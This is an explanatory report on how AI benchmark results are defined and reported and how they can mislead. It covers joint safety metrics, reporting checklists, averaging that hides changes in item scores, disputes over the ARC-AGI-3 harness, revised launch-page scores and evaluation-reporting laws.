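A clearly defined metric can still mislead if it measures only one of the behaviors that matter. A model that refuses every request never leaks a secret, so it would get a perfect score on a metric that measured only safety. NESSiE, one of the benchmarks in the catalogue, therefore has a joint metric, which requires the model to withhold information in one case and provide it in a matching case where the user is entitled to it. Readers can't work out the joint score from the two separate scores. If a model passes 80% of each kind of case, its joint score could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

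Solanke concedes that the catalogue does not count all such clashes. It shows that they exist across several common metrics, but not how often they mislead anyone.

### Which AI did the study test?

Academic papers often omit details readers need to tell which systems a result applies to. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclose whether that mode was on.

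Many of these papers also tested models well behind the best available. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But that figure depends on many estimated dates, because only 18.4% of full-text papers state when the researchers ran their tests. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. This difference may arise because researchers who record dates also choose newer models, or because the estimated dates are too late, which would exaggerate the gap. Readers given only the 10.45-point figure would not know that the gap is much smaller among papers with stated dates.

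Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting which model researchers tested and with what settings. They don't claim that the papers' results are wrong, and newer models may still fail where an older one did.

### What the main proposals cover

STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). The checklist concerns the quality of the report, not of the test, and its first version covers only benchmarks.

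OpenAI's report on the o3 model shows why definitions need updating. OpenAI changed a biology benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, which made the test harder and more realistic. But a reader who didn't know about the change could wrongly compare the result with scores on the original version.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online system of the same name that gathers published results and flags missing information, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form. The system is based on 730 recommendations from 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. It traces each score to a benchmark, a subset of its tasks and a scoring rule. For example, it shows that GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500.

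| | STREAM | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Type of question and scoring method | Scoring rule attached to each result |
| Denominator | Number of test items | Benchmark and subset behind the score |
| Uncertainty | A measure of uncertainty and the number of runs | Analysis and differences between runs |
| Baseline | Human results, or a reason for not having them and another comparison | Pilot tests and baselines |
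| Sensitivity checks | Results under alternative conditions | Flags for differences in set-up |
| Decision threshold | Results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability | Goals and context of the evaluation |
| Disagreement | Notable disputes over interpretation | Flags for conflicting scores from different organisations |

STREAM is more useful than Evaluation Cards to a regulator who must decide whether a model is dangerous, because it covers the step from a score to a conclusion, what evidence would prove that conclusion wrong, and whether the developer specified that evidence in advance. Evaluation Cards is more useful for checking whether two published scores are comparable.

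NIST's documents are voluntary guidance. AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, covers choosing, running and reporting automated benchmark tests. AI 800-3 covers the statistics and distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from estimated accuracy on similar questions. An evaluator could publish an interval and the number of runs, as STREAM recommends, without telling readers which kind of accuracy the interval describes.

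Outsiders can use STREAM to score a developer's report, although the graded report that opens the paper is a stylised example. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. This figure includes results that lack only one setting, so it can be high even when evaluators disclose much of what is needed. If a result needed five settings and evaluators reported each one half the time at random, 97% of results would still lack at least one.

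Where both developers and outside evaluators had reported results for the same test, the outside evaluators had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers had supplied none. Some of the missing settings may have been published but not copied into the database. Readers can rarely check a developer's score against anyone else's, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one source. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time.

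### How a stable average can hide change

Suppose an evaluator tests a model twice, adding irrelevant text to each question the second time, and the average score stays the same. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, shows that very different results could produce the same unchanged average. If one item's score rises by 0.20 and another's falls by 0.20, the average change is zero, although neither item was stable.

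Let δ be the change in an item's score. The headline number is usually the average of δ, in which gains and losses cancel out. The average of |δ|, the size of each change, shows how much item scores moved regardless of direction. Reynolds constructs three cases with 100 items each.

| | What happened to the items | Average change | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | None changed | 0 | 0 |
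| Case B | 50 rose by 0.20 and 50 fell by 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Case C | None changed, but ten were seriously unsafe both times | 0 | 0 |

Reporting both averages distinguishes Case B from Cases A and C, but it can't distinguish A from C because an error that occurs both times doesn't count as a change. A company deciding whether to use the model would also need the absolute failure rates.

Real results can resemble Case B. In 32 comparisons from an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, the median net change was 0.7 percentage points, but the median size of change per item was 6.8 points. A single comparison with exactly those values would have gains averaging about 3.7 points and losses averaging about 3.1 points across all items, or the reverse. The comparisons share questions and related models, so they don't show how common this pattern is elsewhere.

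Publishing the score for every item would let readers check the results. When the questions are secret, Reynolds suggests giving access through a secure system, using an independent auditor, or publishing summaries detailed enough for the decision at hand.

### Making both ARC-AGI-3 scores intelligible

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's memory features. These scores are hard to interpret even for a reader who knows how the harnesses differ.

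A percentage on this benchmark looks like the share of games solved, but it isn't. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the metric is Relative Human Action Efficiency, which compares a model's performance with a human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 62.7% isn't the near-failure it might seem. (The public games are harder than the semi-private ones used for the official scores, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

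Each score also comes from a single run, according to ARC Prize's testing policy, so nobody knows how much it would vary if the test were repeated. The 99.9% was the highest of six results with the adapter, one for each setting of reasoning effort. OpenAI states on its launch page that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". The six results averaged 98.3%, so reporting the highest instead of the average added 1.6 points. The harness had a much larger effect, especially at low effort, where the adapter raised the score by about 80 points in ARC Prize's tests.

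The most misleading part of OpenAI's launch page was a table comparing Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. This reduces the difference from thirteenfold to eightfold. OpenAI had reason to know how much the harness mattered, because five weeks earlier it had reported that similar memory settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

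OpenAI has a good argument for publishing the higher score, since ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, use the same settings. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize originally excluded custom harnesses because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the harness. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. This objection applies less to OpenAI's adapter, which manages memory and isn't built around particular games. But other models may also do much better with a different harness. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built.

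The following statement would be enough for most readers:

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The score compares the model's efficiency with a human baseline rather than measuring the share of games solved. Each figure comes from one run and is the best of six reasoning settings, which ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so it is comparable only with the 62.7%.

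It should also give the number of games, which ARC Prize's post on Astra doesn't state. A headline could say that Astra scored 63% on the standard test and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features.

ARC Prize also helped readers interpret high scores by saying, when it launched the benchmark, that a near-perfect score would not prove that a model had general intelligence. Because it said this before anyone achieved such a score, readers have less reason to suspect that it raised its standard in response to one.

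### Revised scores and selective reporting

OpenAI also changed its launch page after publication. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies and found that Astra's listed hallucination rate had fallen from 4.2% to 2% before returning to 4.2%. Sol's listed score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. Astra scored 39% on the same test, so the revision cut its advantage over Sol from sevenfold to about threefold. OpenAI said that it might reverse the change to Sol's score because the higher score used a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

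OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. But Anka Reuel, who also worked on Evaluation Cards, and fellow researcher Mike Hardy noted that the system card doesn't include the number of items in the hallucination test. With 100 items, the fall from 4.2% to 2% would be about two answers and could easily be chance, but with 10,000 it would be 220 answers, far too many to dismiss as noise.

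An embargoed draft gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result for the adapter at maximum effort. The published score of 99.9% matches the result at high effort. A one-line note could have explained the revision. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, wants such notes to become standard.

Revisions and favourable settings raise the suspicion that developers publish mainly the results that make them look good, and there is some direct evidence that they do. Forlini recalls that Meta denied reports that it had inflated its Llama 4 scores by testing an internal version, but that its former chief AI scientist later admitted the company had "fudged" the scores.

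Ho and colleagues used the data behind their capability index to test whether developers train for certain benchmarks or publish only good results. They compared nine benchmarks for which at least one leading developer had published a score with ten for which none had. Either practice should make models look stronger on the first group. Models did look stronger there, by 0.12 units, or between two and three months of progress at the estimated rate. But when they divided the benchmarks at random, differences at least that large appeared between 10% and 37% of the time, depending on the benchmark used to fix the scale. They therefore found no statistically significant evidence of either practice.

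With only 19 benchmarks, the study could easily miss a moderate effect. The ten leading models in the data were within about 0.2 units of each other, so a bias of 0.12 could change their order if it favoured some developers more than others. The method also can't detect choices made within a benchmark, such as publishing the best of six effort settings. The result is evidence against large, widespread inflation in these data, but it doesn't show that any particular launch table is trustworthy.

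### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the most detailed requirements on evaluation reporting. Signing it is voluntary, and companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, along with random samples of inputs and outputs. They must also explain how they ran and scored each test and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human baselines and across versions and settings. Officials could reconstruct much of a disputed score from this, but the public may see only a summary.

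| State law | Main duties | Effect on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators | Requires results but doesn't prescribe a metric, number of runs or interval |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | These duties don't determine how to score a test |
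| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large developers must undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | Auditors may be able to check figures, but the audit duty doesn't choose a headline |

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban might cover a badly chosen safety metric, but not a misleading comparison on a set of puzzle games. Developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, as Anthropic did in METR's assessment. SB 53 requires them to describe and justify redactions in the documents it covers.

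Leaving specific metrics out of the law has some advantages, since a metric can go out of date quickly. METR's time horizon chart became unreliable above 16 hours within about a year of its introduction, and a law requiring developers to report a 50% time horizon would have forced them to keep reporting it. Legislators could instead require developers to define whatever metric they choose and state the number of tasks and attempts and the settings used to measure it.

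### Cost, secrecy and too much information

Reporting the number of test items costs almost nothing, but running more tests can be expensive. ARC Prize's 12 results for Astra cost about $359,000 at retail prices, and repeating the two headline runs four more times each would add about $180,000. Each result also cost more than the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, which suggests how hard it is for a nonprofit to budget for such checks. Small evaluators should therefore be able to report a single run, as long as they say so.

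Paperwork is a separate burden. Reuel and colleagues argue that evaluators have rarely adopted forms that repeat work they have already done for a model's system card. This is a reason to collect the information automatically, although software can't extract a setting that nobody recorded.

The case for secrecy is stronger for tests of dangerous abilities, because a sample question could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend omitting such details from the public report, showing them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement. The number of questions or runs is much less likely to help an attacker, so security is a weak reason for withholding it.

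A report that answers every item on STREAM's list may be too long for a journalist or minister to use. Evaluation Cards has separate views for researchers and policy readers, but the audit of published results doesn't show whether these views help either group understand scores better. The IPCC experiments suggest that an explanation works best beside the figure it explains. OpenAI's launch page supports this. OpenAI disclosed Astra's different harness in a footnote there, but The Next Web acknowledges that its launch coverage repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without that caveat.

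Complete reports can also leave the reader's question unanswered. In an example from Reynolds, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant documents. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in an AI tool's drafts. A law firm might conclude that the tool's reviewed memos are reliable. But if the tool fails to find a controlling case for 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the finished memos will be seriously defective. Disclosing every task, run and scoring rule from both studies would not reveal this problem, because neither measured how often the tool misses controlling cases. The firm would need to test finished memos on its own kind of work.
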